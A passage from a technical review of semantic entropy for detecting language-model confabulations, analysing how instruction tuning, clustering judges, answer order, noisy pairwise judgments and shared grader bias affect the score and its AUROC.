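|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
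| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

So preference training isn't always the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in Think to its examples, which came from only two other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

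Holding the temperature fixed simplifies the comparison but doesn't make it neutral, because tuning can change the scale of the logits. The recommended setting for the Olmo base model is T = 1, so sampling it at 0.6 probably understates how much its answers vary in ordinary use.

The narrowing in Olmo 3 also looks different from the effect of a lower temperature, which would normally reduce both variety in wording and distance in meaning. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think version, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

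Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of problems right with its most likely response, and the Think version got 93%. Yet every version found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94–97% of problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and tuning made it more reliable. On an instruction-following test, however, 83% of the loss remained when they compared only correct outputs. Lower entropy can therefore mean fewer errors on one task and fewer good alternatives on another.

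Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often the sampled answers to a question all fall into one cluster, which is the extreme case. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to invite common misconceptions, and the standard setting was ten answers at T = 1. All the answers fell into one cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. The effect was far smaller in other families. In a series built on Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and to 4.0% after DPO. Tulu 3, a tuned Llama model, reached 0.5%.

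These figures depend heavily on the clustering. Liu grouped answers by shared pairs of words, so a base model that phrases one answer in ten ways counts as varied. In the main run on the tuned model's answers, 40% of questions had a single cluster under this rule, compared with 79% when Liu used embeddings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the 40% only to 38%, so a mild sharpening of the base model's distribution probably doesn't fully explain the single clusters.

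When every answer falls into one cluster, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. Liu found that the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was still somewhat informative on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. Over all of TruthfulQA, however, its AUROC was only about 0.52, barely above the 0.511 for semantic entropy with an entailment judge on 200 questions. The choice of dataset may explain much of this weak performance. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it whether or not it has been instruction-tuned, and Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA from their predictions for a similar reason.

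Lower semantic entropy after tuning need not reflect a change in what the model knows. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Semantic entropy dropped substantially after tuning, and larger tuned models mostly scored lower than smaller ones. These stories have no correct version, so the drop can't mean that the models became surer of a fact. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy as a measure of creative breadth, and found that it agreed moderately well with human judgements of which model had the broader ideas.

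### AUROC on newer tuned models

Recent error-detection results look poor at first sight. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a review they revised into 2026, tested semantic entropy on three tuned models and obtained these AUROCs:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.542 | 0.577 |
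| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 0.603 |

The average in the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues was 0.790. It would be easy to conclude that tuning has since made the score nearly useless. But the 2024 models were instruction-tuned as well, and although both studies sampled ten answers at T = 1, they differ in several other ways:

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Abbasli and colleagues |
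|---|---|---|
| Clustering judge | GPT-3.5 | DeBERTa |
| Score | Entropy | 1 minus entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters found |
| Graded answer | Sampled at T = 0.1 | Greedy (the likeliest token at each step) |
| Correctness grader | GPT-4 | BLEU above 0.3 |

The division in the second row distorts the confidence score because the number of clusters differs between questions. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is the logarithm of 2 and the confidence is zero. If three answers agree and the other seven all differ, there are eight clusters and the confidence is 0.05. A model that gives eight different answers is therefore scored as slightly more confident than one that gives two. These examples use each cluster's share of the answers, which is enough to show the problem, though the review weights clusters by probability.

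The grading is doubtful too. BLEU measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference, and Abbasli and colleagues themselves warn that it handles wordy answers badly. Llama's average BLEU on TriviaQA was 0.041, so if the threshold of 0.3 decides which answers count as right, at most 14% can have passed. That would be implausibly low for this model on trivia. The other confidence scores also did badly under this grading. For example, the probability of Llama's answer had an AUROC of 0.505.

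Semantic entropy did much better in the temperature studies by Lamb and colleagues and by Cecere and colleagues, which also used tuned models from this period. Cecere and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral's model, but with prompted language models as judge and grader. The review's low figures are probably due more to its scoring and grading than to tuning. To measure the effect of tuning on AUROC, someone would have to run a base model and its tuned version through the same pipeline and account for differences in which questions each gets wrong.

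### Two models with the same recall

Suppose the base and tuned models in the sotorasib example have learned the same things about the drug. The settings-relative view explains their different scores most easily, because the models differ in how readily their answers vary at T = 1 and each score measures that correctly. But on this view the score measures how a model tends to answer, so we can't read it as a measure of what the model has learned.

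Anyone who treats semantic entropy as a property of the model has to say either that tuning made the model more confident without better grounds, so the lower score is right, or that the model is as uncertain as before, so the lower score is wrong. In the second case the error comes from the model's weights, so more samples or a better judge would not remove it.

On the pipeline view, a change in the score after tuning needs no explanation. The score only has to keep predicting errors, and a system with a fixed threshold would need a new threshold.

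We need evidence about recall that doesn't come from counting sampled answers to decide between the two readings open to the model-property view. The 16 attempts on GSM8K are suggestive, but they are samples too. Asking a model to describe a distribution instead of drawing from it gives more direct evidence. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that tuned models can often describe a distribution but fail to sample from it, and attributes the failure to instruction tuning. Liu also cites a method that prompts a tuned model to write out answers with their probabilities, which recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. Information about the alternatives evidently survives in some tuned models. But tuning also shapes the descriptions, and information about which answers are common isn't the same as uncertainty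 about which is right.

A better test would ask both models which amino acid sotorasib binds to, then compare the probabilities they give to cysteine (the C in G12C) and aspartate (the D in G12D). If the tuned model still divides them about 60 to 40, its 97% on the original question reflects a learned way of answering rather than knowledge of the drug. If it strongly favours cysteine, it has probably learned something about the drug, unless tuning made it more confident in its answers to every question. To check for that, the researcher could briefly retrain the tuned model on ordinary text that never mentions the drug. If the old split came back, tuning would have suppressed the second answer without removing what produced it. Measurements of hidden states could provide another check, if they track what the model knows and not just the answer it is about to give.

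## How the clustering judge changes the score

Unlike instruction tuning, switching the clustering judge doesn't change the model's answers, but it can still change the score a great deal. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the discrete score should be zero. If the judge wrongly puts one of them in its own cluster, the clusters contain 90% and 10% of the answers, and the score is 0.33 nats. If it splits them five and five, the score is 0.69 nats, the same as if the model had given two answers with different meanings five times each.

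Splitting clusters never lowers the score, and merging them never raises it. If one judge's clusters are subdivisions of another's, the two scores are related by

$$SE_{\text{fine}} = SE_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_c P(c)\,H_c$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the coarse cluster $c$ and $H_c$ is the entropy of its division into finer clusters. Wrongly separating one answer from a cluster of ten therefore adds 0.33 nats, but separating one from a cluster of five adds 0.25, and breaking up a pair adds 0.14. So a stray split does the most damage when the model is consistent, which is where the score ought to be lowest.

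Wrongly merging two clusters lowers the score most when both are large. For example, the answers KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ by one letter. If a model gives each answer five times and the judge puts all ten in one cluster, the score falls from 0.69 to zero, and the method misses the kind of confabulation it is meant to detect.

### Mistakes and choices

Some splits are clearly mistakes. Suppose a model names a painkiller as "paracetamol" five times and "acetaminophen" five times. If the judge puts these two names for the same drug in separate clusters, the resulting 0.69 nats reflects a gap in the judge's training rather than uncertainty in the model under study.

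The BSkyB question is harder to classify. The judge put the year and the full date in separate clusters, following its rule of two-way entailment, but Farquhar and colleagues blame "overly sensitive semantic clustering" for the high score. Entropy computed without clustering did not flag the answer as a confabulation.

In another of their examples, the judge seems to have applied entailment less strictly. LLaMA 2 Chat was asked which sector of construction refineries and mills belong to. In two of the printed answers it named the industrial sector, and in one the heavy industrial sector. Strictly speaking, "heavy industrial" entails "industrial" but not the reverse, just as the full date entails the year. Yet the judge put all the answers in one cluster, and the paper presents this as a success. Most readers would probably agree with the researchers about both examples, but two-way entailment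 doesn't produce the results they favor.

How small a difference in meaning should count is a choice, so two judges can group the same answers differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a model answers a question about a launch date ten times, giving "1998" four times, "1 October 1998" three times, "October 1998" twice and "1999" once.

| Two answers count as the same if | Cluster sizes | Score (nats) |
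|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| At least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| They name the same decade | 10 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row. They determine how often it mentions the day, but not whether an answer without the day counts as different from one with it. A historian might want the finest rule, while a quiz host might want the middle one.

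Under the finest rule, six answers of "1998" and four of "1 October 1998" score 0.67 nats, the same as six answers of "1998" and four of "1999". Only the first set is consistent with a single launch date. Semantic entropy uses only the sizes of the clusters, so it doesn't distinguish a difference in detail from a disagreement.

The question sometimes determines whether a difference in detail matters. "In which year did the service launch?" makes the day irrelevant, and a judge that is given the question can take this into account. "When did it launch?" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 was given the question and asked whether one possible answer "semantically entails" the other, with no guidance on detail.

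Matta and colleagues take as given an equivalence relation, a rule for when two strings mean the same thing, and define a model's distribution over answers only relative to it. They also assume that all the correct answers to a question belong to one class. That assumption fails for the BSkyB question under strict two-way entailment, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" are both correct but fall into different classes.

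### The order of the answers

The algorithm compares each new answer with only the first member of each cluster, so if the judge is inconsistent, the score can depend on which answer comes first.

Suppose a model gives a city's population as 5.0 million three times, 5.2 million four times and 5.4 million three times. The judge accepts a difference of 0.2 million as rounding but rejects one of 0.4 million. If the first answer is 5.2 million, every other answer matches it and the score is zero. If the first is 5.0 million, the 5.2 million answers join its cluster and the 5.4 million answers form a second, so the score is 0.61. Starting with 5.4 million also gives 0.61. If we shuffle the ten answers at random, the score is zero 40% of the time and 0.61 otherwise, even though the answers and the judge stay the same.

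Kuhn and colleagues looked at their clusters and found no noticeable problem of this kind, since most cases were clear-cut. That is believable for short trivia answers sampled at a moderate temperature, but less reassuring for numbers, lists and long sentences, which can differ by degrees.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used the looser rule in the middle row of the table because their judge for that task, DeBERTa, missed slightly more real entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The looser rule compensates by letting two answers match when the judge detects entailment in only one direction. It would also have grouped the BSkyB answers together.

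However, the looser rule makes the score depend on the order of the answers, even if the judge is perfect. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "12 May 1998", but these two dates contradict each other. The biography test clustered four answers at a time. If two are "1998" and the other two are these dates, the score is zero when "1998" comes first, because all four go into one cluster. When a full date comes first, the other full date gets its own cluster and the score is 0.56. The strict rule avoids this problem in principle, because if A and B truly entail each other, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

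Comparing only with first members also means that later comparisons can't correct a wrong verdict. If an answer fails to match the first one, it starts a new cluster, even if it would have matched the other eight. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) proposes asking for a verdict on every pair. The verdicts form a network in which each answer is a point and each "same" verdict is a link. Spectral clustering, a standard method that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so one missing link hardly affects the grouping.

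The proof assumes that the judge links two answers with one fixed probability if they share a meaning and with a lower one if they don't. If the clusters are also of comparable size, the error from misgrouped answers shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ answers. The method needs either the number of meanings in advance or an estimate of it, which is hard to get from ten answers. A prompted language model can give different verdicts on the same pair when asked twice, but the method allows for this because the network treats each verdict as a random draw.

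### How often judges agree with people

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa on answers from the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, labelling 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA by hand. DeBERTa matched their labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and 95.5% of the CoQA samples, though an appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA. With 300 labels, the TriviaQA figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's entailment judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Lamb and colleagues, who used a version of DeBERTa in 2026, say their own check supports its use for short answers.

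An error rate of a few percent per pair can affect a much larger share of questions. Suppose the judge wrongly separates 7.3% of the answer pairs that share a meaning, and its errors are independent. When all ten answers to a question share a meaning, the judge compares the other nine with the first, and the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.927^9$, or 49%. About half of the questions that should score zero would then score 0.33 or more.

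The real share is probably smaller, because many sampled answers repeat each other word for word and a judge rarely separates those. As a rough check on CoQA, a 4.5% rate of wrong splits would make ten answers with one meaning form at least 1.34 clusters on average. The largest OPT model averaged 1.27 clusters on the questions it answered correctly, including any real differences in meaning, so the rate of wrong splits must have been below 4.5%.

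This also shows why a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If most pairs of answers have the same meaning, a judge that labeled every pair "same" would match human judgments most of the time but never detect uncertainty. To correct a score, we need to know how often the judge separates answers that belong together and how often it merges answers that don't. Kuhn and colleagues don't report these rates separately.

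A judge's accuracy also depends on the answers it is given. The same classifier scored above 92% on ordinary answers but 61% on the garbled ones sampled at T = 1.5. Those 2023 figures come from short answers by plain pretrained models, while the 2024 study clustered full sentences from instruction-tuned models. Longer answers contain more incidental differences that can mislead a judge. If it therefore puts answers with the same meaning in separate clusters more often, the score partly measures variety in wording, which clustering was meant to remove.

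### Changing the judge on the same answers

Giving the same answers to two judges isolates the judge's effect. *The Alignment Tax* comes close to such a test. The word-pair rule put all the answers in a single cluster on 40% of questions, and the embedding method did so on 79%. A single cluster gives a score of zero, so at least 39% of the questions scored zero under one method and above zero under the other. Both methods are cruder than an entailment judge, and two good entailment judges would presumably differ less. The figures also show only that scores changed, not how much the rest of the ranking did.

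Matta and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of the judge by repeating their tests on nine more models with the same judge. This shows whether their findings hold for other models, but it can't rule out a bias in the judge, because the same bias would affect the results for every model.

A change in granularity can raise or lower AUROC, depending on whether differences in detail accompany errors. Take four invented questions with ten answers each:

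| Question | Score if the year and the full date count as different | Score if they count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| A, six answers give the year and four the full date | 0.67 | 0 |
| B, nine answers against one rival | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C, eight answers against two rivals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D, five answers against five rivals | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Suppose the model's graded answers are right on A and B and wrong on C and D. The strict judge then gives an AUROC of 0.75, because it scores A above C, and the lenient judge gives 1. If the graded answer to A is also wrong, say because the model has the wrong date altogether, the strict judge gives 1 and the lenient judge gives 0.67.

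The second case is plausible. A model that sometimes leaves out the day may be unsure of the date, and then the finer clusters carry useful information. A high AUROC can therefore show that a judge's distinctions help predict errors without showing that the judge separates meanings correctly. In the 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for questions and DeBERTa for biographies, partly because of detection performance.

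### What can be learned from a noisy judge

If we settle what counts as the same meaning, any remaining departure from that standard is the judge's mistake. Yu and Liu's October 2026 preprint, *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, examines how well anyone could then estimate semantic entropy. It treats the judge as a noisy channel, like a telephone line that garbles some words.

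In their model, each of $n$ answers has a true meaning, drawn at random from at most $K$ possibilities. The researcher sees only the judge's verdict on each pair of answers, not the meanings. The judge returns "same" with probability $q$ if the two meanings differ and with probability $q + \Delta$ if they match, independently for each pair, so $\Delta$ is the judge's advantage over guessing. For example, a judge that links 95% of matching pairs and 5% of the others has $q = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.9$. The researcher knows $q$ and $\Delta$, perhaps from human-labelled pairs.

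Knowing them makes it possible to correct for the judge's errors on average. Write $A_{ij} = 1$ if the judge links answers $i$ and $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected verdict

$$X_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - q}{\Delta}$$

averages 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the others. Its average over all pairs therefore estimates the probability that two random answers share a meaning, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the meanings. For the question about France, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this is 0.42. Multiplying the corrected verdicts on two pairs that share an answer, $X_{ij}X_{jk}$, similarly gives the probability that three answers share a meaning, which is 0.19. With at most three meanings, only one set of probabilities fits both numbers, and the entropy follows from it. Nobody has to sort the answers into clusters at all.

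The correction adds noise when the judge is weak. If $q = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, a single corrected verdict has a standard deviation of about 50, although it estimates a quantity that is either 0 or 1. The product of two corrected verdicts is far noisier. When there are more possible meanings, the method has to multiply more verdicts together, so it needs a better judge or many more answers.

Yu and Liu prove how far this can go. An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows. They let the judge get weaker as the sample grows, with $\Delta = n^{-\gamma}$, and keep $q$ away from 0 and 1. Consistent estimation for every possible distribution of meanings is then possible exactly when

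$$\gamma < \frac{K}{2K-2}$$

The threshold is 3/4 for three meanings and 2/3 for four, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of meanings, $K$, grows. At or beyond the threshold, the verdicts don't contain enough information for any method to work for every distribution, even though the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly.

Yu and Liu cite a result that, with at most three meanings and $\gamma$ above 1/2, no method can identify a given answer's meaning better, in the limit, than guessing the most common meaning. If $\gamma$ is also below 3/4, a researcher can still estimate the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across meanings, but can't tell which answers share a meaning.

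Rare meanings make estimation harder, as they do when the judge is perfect and the sample is small, but they don't change the threshold. Let $N = n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$ be the effective sample size when the judge is weak. If no meaning is rare, the worst-case squared error shrinks like $1/N$. If up to $s$ meanings may be rare, with $s$ at least 2, it shrinks only like $N^{-1/s}$.

### Judges that confuse some meanings more than others

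A real judge is more likely to confuse 1998 with 1999 than with 1066. If it confused every pair of different meanings equally often, a high rate of "same" verdicts would show that the answers are concentrated on few meanings. Because its errors are uneven, a high rate can also occur when the answers are spread over meanings it tends to confuse. Even a researcher who knows every confusion rate can't distinguish these cases from the overall rate of "same" verdicts alone.

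In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for three meanings. The table gives the fastest rate at which the judge's advantage can shrink before consistent estimation fails. The last column illustrates the scale of that advantage with 10,000 answers.

| The judge's errors | Limiting rate | Advantage at 10,000 answers |
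|---|---|---|
| The same for every pair | $n^{-3/4}$ | 0.0010 |
| Vary by pair, but statistics on up to four answers identify every distribution | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.0022 |
| Vary by pair, and some distributions with different entropies look alike until one compares groups of five answers | $n^{-5/8}$ | 0.0032 |
| Only the rate of recognising a match varies, from meaning to meaning | $n^{-5/8}$ | 0.0032 |

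The results for uneven judges hold for broad classes of error patterns, but not for every possible pattern. When Liu and colleagues drew patterns at random from the class they study, about a quarter belonged in the second row.

Uneven errors also slow estimation where it is still possible. Suppose the judge's advantage shrinks as $n^{-0.6}$. By the paper's rates, halving the worst-case squared error takes about ten times as many answers if the judge's errors are uniform across pairs, and about 180 times as many if they vary by pair.

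### Judges of fixed accuracy

These impossibility results don't apply to a judge whose accuracy stays the same as the sample grows. At the threshold for a uniform judge, the advantage falls from 0.18 with ten answers to 0.03 with a hundred and 0.001 with ten thousand, but DeBERTa's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of answers sampled. If $\Delta$ is fixed at any value above zero, Yu and Liu's upper bound on the error of their method shrinks to zero as the sample grows. So the theory proves that semantic entropy can be estimated with a known, imperfect judge of fixed accuracy, and it would be wrong to cite it as proof that an imperfect judge makes estimation impossible.

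The usual method doesn't get this benefit because it treats every verdict as correct. Suppose every answer has the same meaning and the judge wrongly separates each pair with probability 0.05. As the sample grows, the first cluster gets 95% of the answers, the second gets 95% of the rest, and so on, so the score approaches 0.21 nats instead of zero. Given the error rates, the score from Yu and Liu's method would approach zero.

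However, these guarantees apply to large samples and assume independent errors. A classifier such as DeBERTa gives the same output for the same pair of texts. If it fails to match "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen" once, it will fail every time it compares those two strings, so drawing more samples doesn't correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues allow errors to depend on the two meanings, but not on how the language model words them. Correcting these errors would require error rates for particular wordings.

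The model-property view can treat judge errors as measurement error as long as someone has fixed what counts as the same meaning. A researcher with enough labelled pairs could then estimate the errors and at least partly remove them. But the labels depend on what was chosen to count as the same meaning. If a judge always separates the year from the full date, people who regard the two as the same answer will label this an error, but people who want the day will not. Even if both groups corrected their scores perfectly, they could still report different entropies for the same model.

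## Whether one model can both group the answers and grade them

The clustering judge compares two of the model's answers, while the correctness grader compares one answer with the reference. Both have to decide whether two texts mean the same thing in the context of a question. People who disagree about whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer will also disagree about whether "1998" is right when the reference answer is "1 October 1998". So a language model that is too strict in one job will probably be too strict in the other.

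If one language model both groups the answers and grades them, its mistakes can make semantic entropy look better than it is. When the model is too strict about a question, it separates answers that mean the same thing, which raises the entropy, and it also marks right answers wrong. When it is too lenient, it merges different answers, which lowers the entropy, and marks wrong answers right. For example, if it treats KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same answer, semantic entropy fails to detect the confabulation, but the AUROC doesn't fall because the model also marks the wrong answers right.

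### A model that never makes a mistake

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions about dates and is always right. It gives half its answers as a year and half as a full date, while the reference answer is always a full date. The same judge groups the answers and grades them. It treats a year and a full date as different answers on 500 of the questions and as the same answer on the other 500.

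| | 500 questions, strict judge | 500 questions, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Graded answers that pass | 250 | 500 |
| Graded answers that fail | 250 | 0 |

All 250 failing answers score 0.69. Of the 750 passing answers, 500 score zero and 250 score 0.69. A failing answer therefore outscores two thirds of the passing ones and ties with the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The model made no errors, so this result comes entirely from the judge.

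Suppose a different grader marks the answers. It is also strict on 500 questions, chosen independently of those on which the clustering judge is strict. Again 250 answers fail, but only half of them come from questions with a score of 0.69. Half of the passing answers do too, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Most pairs of judges and graders would fall somewhere between these extremes. If they are equally strict on a share $a$ of the questions, the AUROC in this example is

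$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2a-1}{3}$$

Using one model to both group and grade the answers makes the errors coincide completely, but separate models can also make the same errors. Two models that agree on three quarters of the questions would produce an AUROC of 0.67 even with no real signal.

### Correlated errors and strict circularity

A validation is strictly circular if it could not have failed. Suppose researchers had no reference answers and marked an answer right whenever it agreed with the model's most common answer. Semantic entropy would then predict the marks of almost any model whose consistency varied between questions. A model that always gave the same false answer to a question would be marked right each time.

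In the usual evaluation, the grader sees a reference answer that the clustering judge never sees. If a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero, but any competent grader will mark the answer wrong, even if the same grader also did the clustering. If a model were most consistent where it was wrong, semantic entropy would have an AUROC below 0.5. Liu found an AUROC of 0.511 on TruthfulQA, which is close to chance.

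Using the same model to group the answers and grade them resembles the activity wheel problem that Campbell and Fiske described, where two measures agreed partly because both came from the same device. It can inflate the AUROC, but researchers can estimate by how much.

The score and the grade can share samples as well as a judge. Pishehvar and colleagues grade an answer from the largest cluster, so the graded answer is one of the samples used to compute the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time on every question, and we draw three answers to each. By chance, some questions will get three matching answers and others a split vote. If we grade the majority answer, the AUROC is 0.58. If we grade a separately sampled answer, as Farquhar and colleagues do, it is 0.5. The 0.58 is meaningful for a system that gives its users the majority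 answer, because that answer is right less often when the vote is split. But it comes only from chance differences between the samples, since the model is equally uncertain about every question.

For arithmetic, Pishehvar and colleagues also take the last number in each response as its answer, both for clustering and for grading. If a response reaches the length limit before the calculation is finished, its last number is an intermediate result. Responses cut off at different points will disagree with each other and with the reference, which both raises the score and lowers the grade.

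### Which studies share a judge

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026. Answers were graded by a language model in 26 of them, by measures of word overlap in 19, and by people in six. Of the other 61 papers, only 14 compared their automatic grades with human judgements. The survey records each paper's grader but not its clustering judge, so it doesn't show how often one model does both jobs.

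In several of the studies that matter most here, the two jobs went to different tools:

| | Groups the answers | Grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | DeBERTa | Rouge-L above 0.3 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, question answering | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | DeBERTa | The researchers, by hand |
| Cecere and colleagues | Amazon's Nova Micro | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 |
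| Pishehvar and colleagues | DeBERTa | Matching with the reference answer |

The 2024 question-answering experiments come closest to using one model for both tasks, since both models came from OpenAI and received nearly the same instructions. GPT-3.5 grouped the answers by judging entailment, and GPT-4 graded them by judging whether the proposed and expected answers mean the same "within the context of the question". GPT-4's instruction is slightly more lenient, because a year and a full date can fail strict two-way entailment but still count as the same answer in context. Farquhar and colleagues compared the automatic grades with human judgements and chose GPT-4 because it gave the best results.

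Their BSkyB example resembles the invented case, since the model's answer gives the full date and the reference gives only the year. A grader as strict as the clustering judge would have marked the answer wrong, and the evaluation would have counted the high score as a success. Farquhar and colleagues call that score an error, so they evidently consider the answer correct, and the strict clustering counts against the method here.

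The biography test is less vulnerable to circular validation. The researchers labelled all 150 claims themselves and found 45 of them false, so no automatic grader could repeat the clustering judge's mistakes. Discrete semantic entropy still had a higher AUROC than both comparison methods. But with only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and probably more because the claims come from only 21 biographies.

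### How much a shared judge could add

In practice a model makes real errors, and only some questions have answers that a judge could plausibly treat either way. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are ordinary, and the model gets 300 of those wrong. Semantic entropy is 0.69 on 60% of the questions the model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, and zero on the rest, so the AUROC on these 900 questions is 0.70. The other 100 are like the date questions. The model is always right, and the judge is strict on half of them.

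With accurate grades, the AUROC over all 1,000 questions is 0.68. If the judge also does the grading, it marks 25 correct answers wrong and the AUROC rises to 0.71. This grader would agree with people on 97.5% of the answers, which most researchers would consider excellent. If it made the same number of errors at random, the AUROC would fall to 0.67. A grader's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether its errors raise or lower the AUROC.

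The gain grows with the number of doubtful questions. It would reach 0.10 if about 350 of the 1,000 questions were like the ones about dates, and the grader would still agree with people on 91% of the answers. A gain of 0.10 is about the size of semantic entropy's lead over entropy without clustering in the 2024 study (0.790 against 0.691). Entropy without clustering doesn't depend on the clustering judge, so it wouldn't get the same gain.

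Shared errors seem unlikely to explain the whole lead. For that, a third of the questions would have to allow two forms of the right answer, the model would have to use each form about half the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have to be strict on the same questions. But shared errors could account for a few hundredths.

### What graders get wrong

A grader can share a bias with the clustering judge even if the two have nothing else in common. Santilli and colleagues found that the length of an answer affects both uncertainty scores and graders. Rouge-L is a clear example. Suppose the reference is a single word and the model gives a right answer of $n$ words that includes it. In its usual form, Rouge-L combines precision, here $1/n$, with recall, here 1, and gives

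$$F = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, every right answer of six words or more fails. "BSkyB's digital service was launched in 1998" has seven words and scores 0.25 against the reference "1998".

Long answers can also raise semantic entropy. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several of its answers named Canberra but added invented details. The entailment classifier put them in separate clusters, so the entropy was near its maximum even though the answers agreed on the city. Rouge-L would probably mark such answers wrong. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with DeBERTa and graded them with Rouge-L, so they didn't use one model for both, but the two methods may still share a bias against long answers. Their models mostly gave short answers, which limits the effect of any such bias.

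Santilli and colleagues found that graders that agree well with people are less affected by this bias. Ilia and Aziz examined the bias that remains. They used four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which are ambiguous, and a person marked every answer. Ilia and Aziz then computed the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores with the human marks and again with the marks of automatic graders, which ranged from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini. For semantic entropy, they used DeBERTa to cluster the answers.

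They call a grader good if its F1 score against the human marks is above 0.7, medium if between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad if below 0.3. F1 combines the share of the grader's passed answers that are right with the share of all right answers that it passes. The table shows some of their results.

| | AUROC with human marks | Change with good graders | Change with medium graders | Change with bad graders |
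|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 8B, ambiguous AmbigQA | 0.68 | −0.09 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Confidence the model states in words, Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Entropy without clustering, Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

In the first two rows, semantic entropy looked worse when good automatic graders marked the answers than when humans did. So there is no sign here that automatic grading makes semantic entropy look better than it is when a separate classifier does the clustering, although each row covers only 100 answers.

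In the last row, the score and the grade share a bias without sharing a judge. Entropy without clustering was the worst of the seven scores according to the human marks, but with bad graders its AUROC rose to 0.96 and it usually ranked first. The bad graders include exact matching, and short answers are the ones that match the reference exactly. A model probably also repeats short answers word for word more often than long ones, which gives short answers a low entropy over wordings. Both the score and the grade then depend on wording, whether or not the answer is right.

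Ilia and Aziz also found that graders with almost the same F1 can rank the seven scores differently. They attribute this to which answers each grader gets wrong. If a grader marks a correct answer wrong, the method gets undeserved credit each time AUROC compares that answer with a correct answer that passed and has a lower uncertainty score, and an undeserved penalty each time the answer that passed has a higher one. These effects can cancel out. On TriviaQA with Llama 8B, the errors of Rouge-L with a threshold of 0.1 were spread similarly over the range of semantic entropy and had little net effect, but they made the model's stated confidence look worse.

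Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for the distortion caused by grading errors that depend on the question. The distortion grows with the number of mislabelled answers and with how differently the score ranks those answers and the rest. However, the formula assumes that when two right answers are compared and one is mislabelled, either is equally likely to have the higher score. For the model that never makes a mistake, the mislabelled answers systematically have higher scores, so the formula leaves out the effect that produces the 0.83.

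### Checking with programs

Computer programs can be grouped by meaning without a language model. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, run each program on a set of test inputs and group programs that give identical outputs on all of them. Grading can also be automatic, but it requires the expected outputs as well, since a program passes if its outputs match them.

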